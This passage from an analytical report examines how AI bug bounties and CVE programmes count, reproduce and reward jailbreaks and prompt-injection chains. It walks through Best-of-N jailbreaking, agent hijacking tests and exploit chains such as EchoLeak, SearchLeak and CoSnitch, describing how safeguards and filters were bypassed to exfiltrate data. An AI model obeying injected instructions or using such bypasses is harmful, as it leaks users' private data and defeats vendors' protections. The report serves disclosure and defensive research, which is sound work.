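Anthropic's security bounty covers ordinary bugs but excludes jailbreaks. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty, and Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can fully reproduce. It goes further for Claude Code, which asks the user's permission before running certain commands. Anthropic is still working on a broad repair for ways around that permission step, and it warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair will cover them.

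Microsoft goes further still by excluding patterns and categories for which it is already investigating broad mitigations, since an investigation may not lead to a repair. Anthropic names the problem it is working on, so finders can work on something else. Microsoft's terms don't list the excluded categories, so a finder may learn only after submitting a report that the whole category was excluded.

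Another example from a known category may teach Microsoft little, unless it is one that the planned mitigation would miss. The terms leave some room for such a report, because Microsoft reviews submissions case by case and may publicly credit a finder whose report leads to a fix, even without a payment. Finders would have more reason to look for these gaps if Microsoft firmly promised to pay for any reported jailbreak that still works once the mitigation is in place.

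A repair can also be too broad to use for counting findings. If the vendor blocks every question about poisons, the researcher's story and the student's encoded request both stop working, although they have nothing else in common. The count depends on the repair, as it does under the CVE rules, and here the vendor chooses the repair. Finders can respond by holding back a second prompt until the first repair is live, then reporting that prompt as a new discovery.

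Even a fix aimed at one technique may not show whether two jailbreaks are the same finding. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, verified this. If another prompt gets through, it may be one of the few cases the classifier misses, or it may use a new technique. The triager has to look at how the prompt works to tell which.

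Technique and repair are therefore useful together. A triager can provisionally sort the student's report by technique on the day it arrives, then reopen it if the prompt still works after the repair. The student may have to wait for part of the reward, but the vendor can no longer close the report by citing a repair that turns out not to cover it.

### What the second finder gets

Mistakes about duplicates do less harm when the second finder also gets paid. 0DIN accepts only original, unpublished bugs. But under its October 2026 terms, people who report the same finding within seven days of the first report split the bounty, provided the finding is of medium severity or higher. If one report is better, its author gets an additional amount. The student, who reported a day after the researcher, would lose about half the reward instead of all of it.

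For low-severity findings, 0DIN pays the first finder the full bounty, the second 50% of it and the third 20%. Later finders get only credit. If the full bounty is $500, 0DIN could pay $850 for one finding. This is generous to people who discover the same jailbreak independently, but it also rewards a finder who passes a jailbreak to two friends. 0DIN has discretion over every payment, so it could refuse to pay if it noticed. Splitting a fixed sum, as 0DIN does for more serious findings, removes the incentive to share a jailbreak this way.

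0DIN also encourages finders to send a short summary first and promises to tell them within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and what it might be worth, which saves some wasted work. The sharing rules make a wrong decision about duplicates less harmful, but the decision is no easier because the terms do not define when two jailbreaks are duplicates.

### Did the 2026 rating debate settle the unit?

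The question became more prominent in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with its Project Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's draft uses the "jailbreak technique" as the unit it rates. One factor in the rating is breadth, or how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. The rating therefore depends on whether two prompts use the same technique, but the draft has no rule for deciding this. If the researcher's story works on three hacking tasks and an encoded version works on three others, they could be one broad technique or two narrower ones.

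This reverses the usual incentive to split a discovery. A finder who wants a high severity rating has reason to present everything as one technique, and a vendor that wants to look secure would rather acknowledge two narrow jailbreaks than one broad one.

Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's draft with CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, and mainly criticises the draft for leaving out context. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. That criticism is fair, but the comparison also shows a second gap. The draft leaves whoever rates a jailbreak to decide where it begins and ends, whereas a CNA has usually made that decision for an ordinary vulnerability before anyone scores it with CVSS.

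## How often must an attack succeed to be reportable?

A triager has to reproduce the student's jailbreak before deciding whether it is new. The SQL bug in the online shop is rarely hard to reproduce, because the same input gives the same result every time. A chatbot, however, may answer a forbidden question and then refuse the identical question a minute later. The vendor therefore has to decide how often an attack must work to be reportable. For one kind of attack, OpenAI requires it to work at least half the time.

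### Why the same prompt works once and then fails

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program around it picks one at random using those probabilities. If there is a 30% chance of picking an opening that leads to compliance rather than refusal, the same prompt succeeds in about three tries out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable. However, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial models still gave varying answers at temperature 0. The paper attributes this to small rounding differences and to vendors spreading the computation over many machines.

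The vendor may also change the product between tries. It can replace the model behind an unchanged name, edit the system prompt or adjust a filter without telling anyone. The finder sees only that the prompt has stopped working, and can't easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the attack failed by chance.

For an agent, the success rate also depends on the surrounding text. An email assistant reads a planted message together with the user's request, the earlier conversation and perhaps other emails. The planted instruction may work when the user asks for a summary but fail when they ask for a translation. A finder who tests in a nearly empty account could measure a very different success rate from the one a real victim would face.

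Two people with identical outputs can report different success rates because they define success differently. Hughes and colleagues counted any answer with information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if the answer was incomplete. Anthropic's test of its classifiers required detailed answers to all ten questions. Automatic judges also make errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 tries. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every output that their automatic judge flagged.

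### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that could cause real harm but may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It runs alongside the company's older security bounty, and the two teams can pass reports to each other. The programme covers three areas:

- **Agents.** This includes third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It also includes agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful actions if the finder can point to plausible and material harm.
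- **OpenAI's proprietary information.** An example is a model output that reveals confidential information related to the model's reasoning.
- **Accounts and the platform.** Examples are getting around controls on automated use and evading a ban. Gaining access to data or features without permission belongs in the security bounty.

For third-party prompt injection, OpenAI requires that the attacker's text hijack the agent "reliably" and that the behaviour be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI does not give a number of trials or define a trial, so a finder could reasonably test one user request twenty times or twenty requests once each.

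Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in separate private programmes such as the biological bounties. The announcement also excludes general content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine.

Reports outside the three areas may still earn a reward if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes a similar condition for the whole programme. The finder must identify a design or implementation issue in an active product, and clear recommended steps must be able to address it. OpenAI said it wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward requests for general product improvements. According to SecurityWeek, the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues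 with recommended mitigations.

As with the Copilot reports, a finder is better off naming a specific defect than a general weakness. If a planted email makes an agent forward private messages, a report saying "the agent should ask before sending mail to a new address" would probably meet the condition, while one saying "the model should ignore instructions in emails" would not.

The 50% rule also seems less strict than it looks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes programme terms under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with high impact if the finder proves that the result isn't a fluke. The post nevertheless criticises 50% as far too high, because some vulnerabilities can do substantial damage even if they work only once. Its author found six rewarded reports and an average recent payment of $250, the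 programme's minimum. Six is too few to tell whether the threshold discourages people from reporting, and the author thinks the most likely explanation for these figures is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust.

### What other programmes require

Microsoft requires a Copilot vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, but doesn't specify how often the attack must succeed. It asks for the conversation ID, which should help its staff find the session in which the attack worked. This gives the finder evidence beyond the copied prompt, which may not work again.

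Microsoft has treated reliability as a matter of report quality. *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, which covers reports submitted before 20 October 2026, places a report without a reliable demonstration in the lowest of three quality levels. A reliable demonstration must work "within a reasonable period of time", which could allow several attempts. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot event of early 2026, the most natural category for a prompt injection was "inference manipulation". A critical case in that category earned $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a low-quality one.

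The Copilot terms revised on 20 October 2026 offer $8,000 for a complete report of the same kind and $800 for an incomplete one. If a complete report needs a reliable demonstration, as the two higher quality levels did, an attack that works only occasionally has become much less profitable to report. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation when it assigns severity, so an unreliable attack may also earn less because of a lower severity rating.

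Mozilla's 0DIN *AI Bug Bounty* bases its reward tiers on what an exploit can do, how reproducible it is and how broadly it affects deployed systems. This seems better suited to AI than a single cut-off, since an attack that rarely succeeds but is very damaging can still earn a reward. However, the reward is harder for a finder to predict, because 0DIN's reviewers have to weigh the three factors against each other.

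### Seven successes in ten

Suppose a finder tests an injection ten times and it works seven times. The observed rate is 70%, which looks comfortably above OpenAI's threshold. But ten trials leave a lot of room for luck, and a 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of trials, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

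If an attack succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is (0.892 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 40% to 89%, so the true rate could be below 50%. With 15 successes in 20 trials, the interval is about 53% to 89%, which is decent evidence that the attack meets the 50% threshold. If the observed rate stays at 70%, 20 trials aren't enough, because 14 successes give an interval of about 48% to 85%. With 21 successes in 30 trials, the lower end rises to 52%.

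The vendor's check has the same problem. Suppose a triager runs ten trials and accepts the report if at least five succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 60% fails this check about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% passes it about 37% of the time. A finder with the weaker attack could also run three batches of ten and submit only the best one, which has at least five successes about 75% of the time. The total number of trials, including failures, is therefore part of the evidence.

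These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the true rate stays constant. If the vendor updates the model partway through the trials, the interval describes a mixture of two versions.

### An attack that works 2% of the time

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time is nowhere near 50%. But an attacker who can try it 100 times independently succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. More generally, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is now the true rate per try and *N* the number of tries:

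| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

For an attacker who can easily try 1,000 times, all four attacks are almost equally good, but only the last one meets OpenAI's threshold. An indirect injection is often easy to repeat, since an attacker can send the same email to 10,000 people. If the injection works 2% of the time, about 200 of their agents would follow it. An injection that steals password-reset codes at that rate is clearly a more serious problem than one that works 90% of the time and makes an agent write a silly summary.

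The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent. The 2% could be an average over users, with the attack always working on the 2% who have a particular setting and never on anyone else. An attacker who emailed 10,000 people would still reach about 200 victims, but sending the email 100 times to one chosen person would still have only a 2% chance of working.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes a related point about measurement. If *k* of *M* recorded tries succeeded, the chance that *N* of them, picked at random, include a success is exactly

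1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*)/C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 successes in 100 recorded tries, a random 25 include at least one success 44% of the time. But the result describes an attacker's chances only if the tries are genuinely different, which requires either that the attacker varies the prompt or that the model or its defences behave randomly. If the same text always gets the same answer, 100 tries amount to one.

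### Why a vendor would still want a threshold

OpenAI's announcement gives no specific reason for choosing 50%, but a vendor has practical reasons for some minimum. An engineer can't investigate a failure that never recurs. Models also produce odd outputs by chance, so without a minimum a finder could run thousands of prompts and submit every strange result. Piao and colleagues also found that poor reproducibility was among the reasons for exclusions.

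A low success rate also means that checking a repair takes more attempts. If an attack used to work half the time and the repair had no effect, five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time. For an attack that used to work 2% of the time, the vendor would need about 150 consecutive failures to get similar confidence. Human reviewers may have to read some of those outputs, and the vendor could have to repeat the tests after a single change to the model.

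OpenAI gives a more explicit reason for excluding jailbreaks. In the 2024 terms of its security bounty, hosted by Bugcrowd, it explains that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is a reason to handle such issues in another programme, but it has little to do with how often they occur, since a jailbreak is no easier to fix when it works every time.

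These reasons justify asking for proof that an effect is real, and a finder can prove that a rare attack works by running more trials. With 20 successes in 1,000 tries, the Wilson interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%. No reasonable triager would call that a fluke, even though the rate is far below 50%. A vendor worried about too much checking work could ask for more trials when the rate is low and reserve that work for attacks with serious consequences. The exception quoted in the forum post seems to allow this.

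### Best-of-N and the choice of trial

Hughes and colleagues showed in 2024 how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and generated many random variations of each, for example by scrambling characters or changing capitalization. For each request, they sent variations to a model until it gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries.

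Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the harmful requests when asked once in plain wording. With up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, it gave a harmful answer to 78% of the requests, and GPT-4o did so for 89%. Up to 100 versions were enough for 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 versions cost $9 and drew harmful answers to 50% of the requests. Altering the prompts contributed more than chance in the model's sampling. At 500 tries, it worked at least 3.5 times as well as resending the original prompt on the three text models reported.

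The researchers then sent each successful prompt another 100 times. Text prompts produced harmful answers about 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. The paper reports the average inconsistently. Its introduction gives about 20%, but its figures for individual text models average about 29%. At temperature 0, prompts tended to succeed either almost every time or almost never.

Whether Best-of-N would meet a 50% threshold depends on what counts as one trial. If the finder reports one saved prompt, a trial means sending that prompt again, and the average text prompt falls below the threshold. If the finder reports the whole procedure, a trial means taking a new harmful request and making up to 10,000 tries to find a prompt that works, and the procedure easily meets the threshold on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A vendor that counts techniques as the reportable unit should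 therefore measure how often the full search succeeds and state how many tries it allows.

A finder can use a short search to forecast the result of a longer one. The forecast may be useful for planning a test, but it is weaker evidence in a report than tries that somebody has run. Hughes and colleagues reported that success rates roughly followed a power law in the number of tries, and their forecasts of the final result from 1,000 tries were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rates follow a clean power law and attributes an apparent change at large numbers of tries to the limited size of the datasets.

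### Repeated attempts to hijack agents

Best-of-N concerned jailbreaks, which OpenAI's programme excludes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, part of NIST, covers indirect prompt injection, to which the 50% rule applies. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates workspaces, travel bookings, Slack channels and bank accounts. An agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet encountered planted instructions while doing an ordinary task. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

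The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. A success rate therefore also depends on how much effort went into adapting the attack, and a finder's first version may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve.

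CAISI also selected five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate on a single attempt was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, presumably because an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the figure for at least one success in 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. The lower result suggests that some combinations of user task and attack failed on nearly every attempt, while others succeeded within a few. Even 25 failures in a row wouldn't show that a combination was safe, because an attack with a true success rate of 5% fails that many times in a row about 28% of the time.

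CAISI later helped analyse a much larger public competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

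The 0.5% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 50% because participants sent many different prompts. A few prompts may have worked nearly every time while the rest never worked, or many may have worked occasionally. Only repeated trials of each successful prompt would show which happened. The competition is better evidence of how much effort an attacker needs than of how reliable any particular finding is.

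### What a reproducible report records

A vendor can repeat a finder's test only if it knows the conditions. For the planted email that makes an agent forward private messages, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | The agent's name, the exact model identifier if visible, and whether the finder used the website or the programming interface |
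| Settings | Temperature if adjustable, active tools, permissions, memory and any optional filters |
| Starting conditions | New session, test inbox with 30 ordinary emails, user asks for a summary |
| Number of trials | 20, decided beforehand; 15 succeeded and 5 failed |
| Success criterion | A private message reaches the outside address; an offer to send it does not count |
| Judge | The finder checked the receiving inbox after every trial |
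| Date | Date and time of each trial, including the time zone |

The record should include the exact planted text, sent privately, and the output of every trial, including failures. A finder who varied the text between tries should describe how and state the maximum number of tries. If the finder tested several versions before choosing this one, the 20 trials should come after that choice, or the reported rate will probably be too high.

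The date of the trials matters most when the vendor gets a different result. If the vendor repeats the same 20 trials a month later and only two succeed, chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The vendor can check whether the model, a filter or the system prompt changed between the two dates, instead of closing the report because the attack "does not reproduce".

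## Is an agent exploit chain one vulnerability or several?

A vendor that has reproduced the planted-email attack still has to decide how many vulnerabilities the attack uses. Data leaks only if the assistant reads a stranger's text, follows the instructions in it, opens the user's messages and sends them somewhere the attacker can read them. Vendors have counted such exploit chains differently. Microsoft gave one CVE ID to an attack on Copilot that depended on three weaknesses, while three weaknesses in a tool maintained by Anthropic each have their own ID.

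### Four links and their owners

Attacks that steal data through an agent usually have four links. Untrusted text enters, the model follows instructions in it, the agent uses a tool or permission to reach private data, and the agent sends the data out. Willison (2025) recognised his "lethal trifecta" in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The first, third and fourth links match the three parts of the trifecta, and the second connects them.

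The product's maker decides which outside text reaches the model and can often restrict it, for example by making the user confirm a prompt that arrives in a link. It is harder to stop the model from obeying planted instructions. The model's developer can train it to resist them, and the product's maker can filter suspicious text, but neither can promise that this will always work. The developer and the maker may also be different companies. Microsoft 365 Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

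The maker and the customer share control over permissions, since a customer can disconnect an app that the agent doesn't need. Embrace The Red describes the exit as the only link where anyone can realistically enforce a limit. The exit often involves another owner, such as the team behind a website that the product trusts.

### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim only had to click a genuine Microsoft link.

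Copilot treated the search text in a link as instructions, so an attacker could tell it to find an email and put the contents into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and requested the image immediately. This is a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

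The browser still couldn't contact the attacker's server, because the page's Content Security Policy limited the sites from which it could load content. But the policy allowed Bing, whose image search would fetch an image from any address contained in a request, so Bing's server sent the data to the attacker.

Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and UC Today reports that the company confirmed it had fixed the weaknesses. Varonis doesn't explain how Microsoft fixed them or why it issued a single ID. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* comes closest to explaining the single ID, saying that Microsoft assigned it to the attack chain. The owners and repairs below are therefore inferred from the components involved, partly based on Varonis's advice to defenders.

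| Link | Likely owner | Possible repair | Harm alone? | Separately reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: text in a link runs as a prompt | Copilot Search team | Treat the text only as a search, or ask the user to confirm | Little, because the attacker sees no answer | Yes |
| Obedience: the model follows the text | Microsoft and the model's developer | Training and filters, both partial | No | No, this is a known weakness |
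| Permission: Copilot searches everything the user can open | Microsoft and the customer | Restrict what a prompt from a link can reach | No, this is the product's purpose | Usually not |
| Exit: the browser loads images too early | Copilot's web interface team | Make the answer safe before the browser displays it | Only with another way to inject text | Yes |
| Exit: Bing fetches the attacker's address | Bing, or whoever maintains the list of trusted sites | Restrict the fetching, or take the service off the list | Little | Probably |

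The table has three reportable items, which are the same three that Varonis counted. Two of them belong to the exit.

### Links that need each other

By the fixability test, SearchLeak is three vulnerabilities, because fixing one would leave the other two. If Microsoft made Copilot ignore instructions in links, the browser would still load images too early, and an attacker could try to exploit that with an instruction in an email. In the CVE Program's buffer-overflow example, by contrast, repairing the oversized number also removes the overflow. The main argument for giving SearchLeak one ID is that the CVE rules treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, and Varonis calls each part of the chain "necessary". But three conditions can all be necessary for an attack without depending on each other.

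The requirement that a vulnerability have a security impact is a better argument for one ID. No single weakness in SearchLeak lets an attacker read anyone's email as long as the other safeguards hold. A CNA that examined each weakness alone could therefore conclude that only the combination is a vulnerability.

By this reasoning, a product with several layers of protection could have many broken safeguards and no vulnerabilities, because the more safeguards a vendor adds, the less often a hole in one of them does harm by itself. A better test seems to be whether the vendor would still want to repair a link after repairing the others. Microsoft clearly would for the early-loading image, since the image gets past a safeguard built to stop it. It is less clear for Bing, because its image search works by fetching images from outside addresses.

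Microsoft's count is still defensible, since uncertainty about fixability favours a single ID. The CVE Program also doesn't apply rule changes retroactively, so the older IDs discussed here don't breach the rules even if they don't match the current tests.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak needed no click. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions, which Copilot followed when the employee later asked it an ordinary question. Ravia's team reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a full fix on its servers in May and published a single ID, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June.

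Accounts differ on how many parts the chain has. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain but four bypassed safeguards, and Reddy and Gujral list six steps. Some of those steps are poor candidates for an ID. Copilot is designed to retrieve emails, so retrieving this one was normal behavior, and the instruction not to mention the email afterwards only helped to hide the attack. Ravia also describes filling the email with headings on many topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wider range of questions. This makes the exploit more reliable, but it isn't a separate defect that an engineer could fix.

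The classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the email because it was written as if to a human reader. The CVE rules advise against counting such bypasses of imperfect detection. The filter that removes outside links had a more specific flaw, since it didn't recognise a less common way of writing a link. That flaw could reasonably have had its own ID.

The list of trusted sites failed in two places. Ravia first found a way out through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the victim had to accept an invitation. The team then found one through Microsoft Teams that required nothing from the victim. Microsoft could close either route and leave the other open, so the fixability test supports a separate ID for each, plus one for the filter.

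Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove links and images from incoming outside content, and reported options to restrict Copilot's outside communication. Neither would necessarily deal with every trusted site that fetches addresses on request. Ravia's 2025 list already included Bing, the site through which SearchLeak sent its data in 2026. Bing's image search may not have been exploitable in 2025, and Microsoft may have checked it. But an ID for the exit alone would have given people an obvious reason to test the other sites on the list, whereas an ID for the whole of EchoLeak mostly showed that EchoLeak no longer worked.

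### CoSnitch and the Copirate reports

CoSnitch is harder to defend as a single vulnerability. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three weaknesses in Copilot Personal. The first was an undocumented setting in a link that made Copilot run a prompt as soon as the page opened. The second let Copilot put private data from connected apps into a web address and visit that address, which delivered the data to the attacker. The third let a malicious web page write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page.

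The memory attack doesn't need the crafted link, and the planted instruction stays until the user deletes it, even if they change their password. Microsoft could fix this weakness by having Copilot ask before it saves a memory, but that wouldn't stop the data theft. Varonis considers each of the three weaknesses a serious risk on its own. Both the fixability and interdependence tests therefore support at least two IDs, but Microsoft gave all three weaknesses a single ID, CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar.

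TechRadar also notes that nobody outside Microsoft knows how the company fixed CoSnitch, and speculates that it told Copilot not to explain its own safeguards. Varonis had learned of the undocumented setting by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. That instruction alone would repair none of the three weaknesses. A single ID doesn't show which of them Microsoft repaired, or whether it repaired them all when it shipped the patches on 18 August 2026.

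Another group of Copilot findings is direct evidence that flaws under one ID can be fixed independently. In late 2025, Embrace The Red sent Microsoft five reports about planting false memories and stealing data, and it associates the findings with one ID, CVE-2026-24299. Microsoft reported the memory problems fixed in December 2025 but did not close the main route for stealing data until 5 March 2026.

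### Three IDs for Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic maintains a server that lets a model operate Git, a program that records changes to files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three vulnerabilities in it, each with its own CVE ID. One tool could turn any directory into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). Another passed unchecked options to Git, which let an attacker overwrite files (CVE-2025-68144). The server also failed to confine its operations to the repository its operator had chosen (CVE-2025-68145).

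The published count of three fits the tests well. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists version 2025.9.25 as the fix for the first problem, which Anthropic solved by removing the tool. The other two remained until version 2025.12.18, according to The Hacker News (2026). At least two of the three are also harmful alone, since one lets an attacker overwrite a file and another gives access to somebody else's repository. None of the IDs covers the model's tendency to follow injected instructions. SecurityWeek reports that Cyata assumed an attacker can influence a model through prompt injection and looked for missing checks in the server.

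None of the three IDs covers the worst result, which is an attacker running code on the machine. This was possible when the agent also had access to a second server that can write files, because an attacker could combine the two. The second server isn't obviously defective, since writing files is its purpose. Someone who read only the record for CVE-2025-68143, which INCIBE lists as medium severity, could underestimate the danger. Cyata therefore advised customers to update and to review which servers they combine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*.

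Separate IDs also had a practical use that doesn't apply to Copilot. Customers install the Git server themselves, so somebody running a version from between the two releases could look up which problems remained. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so its customers had nothing to install.

### Tenable's seven ChatGPT findings

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) splits its findings further, into seven "vulnerabilities and attack techniques" in ChatGPT. That phrase mixes two units, so the seven can't be compared with Cyata's three. Tenable also chose the split itself. Findings like these typically get no CVE ID, as Keller observed, but Tenable gave several of them separate advisories.

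Tenable published separate advisories for a way to inject prompts into ChatGPT and a way to get data out. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a link that made ChatGPT run a prompt, much as in SearchLeak. The other advisory covers ChatGPT's link safety check, which always trusted Bing addresses even though some redirected to other websites. An attacker could combine flaws like these into a complete attack. In an example reported by SecurityWeek, someone plants a prompt in a blog's comments, the user asks ChatGPT for a summary, and the user's chat history leaks through a Bing address.

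The exit looks like a separate vulnerability because somebody else found it too. Tenable acknowledges similar research on bypassing the link check, which it learned about only after sending its report. If two finders reach the same faulty check through different attacks, giving each chain one ID would record the same defect twice. However, OpenAI's fix for the entry both blocked automatic submission of prompts and improved the link check, so its engineers may not have treated the entry and exit as entirely separate.

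Splitting the findings into separate entries was useful when they became public in November 2025. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns* that OpenAI had resolved some of the seven flaws but not others. Leaving a single entry open would have hidden the repairs, and closing it would have been wrong while some flaws remained.

### What each count rewards

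A finder whose chain is assigned three IDs can cite three discoveries and may collect three rewards. But a finder who reports each link separately may get nothing, because the vendor can reply that the link does no harm by itself. Few bounty programmes would pay much for a report that Bing fetches images, for example. Finders therefore have reason not to report a broken safeguard until they have a complete attack. Ravia's team had a working chain that needed one click, and went on to build one that needed none. Waiting for a stronger attack makes the report more convincing, but the vendor may learn of the first broken safeguard later.

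With a single ID, the vendor reports one vulnerability instead of three but may have to accept a higher severity rating. Moshe Bernstein of Tenable told SecurityBrief UK that the ChatGPT flaws seem small individually but together form a complete attack. Rating SearchLeak's three links separately would probably have produced modest scores. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft called the whole chain critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

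The bigger problem with merging is that fixing any one step stops the chain, even if the others remain unfixed. Suppose Microsoft had only made Copilot display its answers safely. It could truthfully have announced that SearchLeak no longer worked, while URLs still ran as prompts and Bing still fetched any address. Separate items would give each team something to close, but they would also create more work, and a team could reasonably object to an item for a feature that behaves as designed.

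A CNA can get much of the benefit of splitting without issuing more IDs. The CVE Program recommends that CNAs explain how IDs, repairs and counting decisions relate when useful, and they can do this in the record's description. A record for SearchLeak could list the three weaknesses and the date Microsoft repaired each one. If one turned out to be unrepaired, the rules would let Microsoft split the assignment and give that weakness a new ID.

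### The July 2026 forum

Some people want CVE records to represent chains more directly. At the CVE Program's online forum on 30 July 2026 about the growing number of vulnerabilities found with AI, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that defenders may not learn enough about an actual attack path from individual vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), he wanted CVE information to capture exploit paths and the relationships between vulnerabilities when these affect real-world risk.

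This would help most with split cases such as the Git server, where the danger comes from a combination that no single record describes. It would help less with Copilot, because a record can't link to weaknesses that have no IDs of their own. It would also need information that CNAs often lack. For example, the company that assigns an ID to the Git server doesn't know which other servers a customer has connected.

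Other speakers saw a more limited role for CVE. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security called it a naming system, and Ray Carney of Tenable argued that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether defenders should fix it first. On that view, chains belong in the tools that defenders use to set priorities. Participants at the forum also reported large backlogs, and some preferred stability to new features because resources are limited. They supported further work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

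## How should an attack that works on many vendors' products be counted?

SearchLeak combined several weaknesses in one company's product. Other attacks, such as the researcher's 40 prompts, use one trick against many companies' products. People have recorded these *transferable* attacks in one note for all the vendors, under a separate CVE ID for each product, or as a named technique with no identifier. The best choice depends partly on why the attack transfers.

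### Why attacks transfer

Developers train language models on much of the same web text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so different models can have the same blind spots. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by using a program to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless characters, that made open models comply with harmful requests. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. The researchers then tried the suffixes on closed models. At least one of several suffixes worked for roughly 87% of requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% on Claude 2. One of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which the researchers thought might explain the high rates on OpenAI's models.

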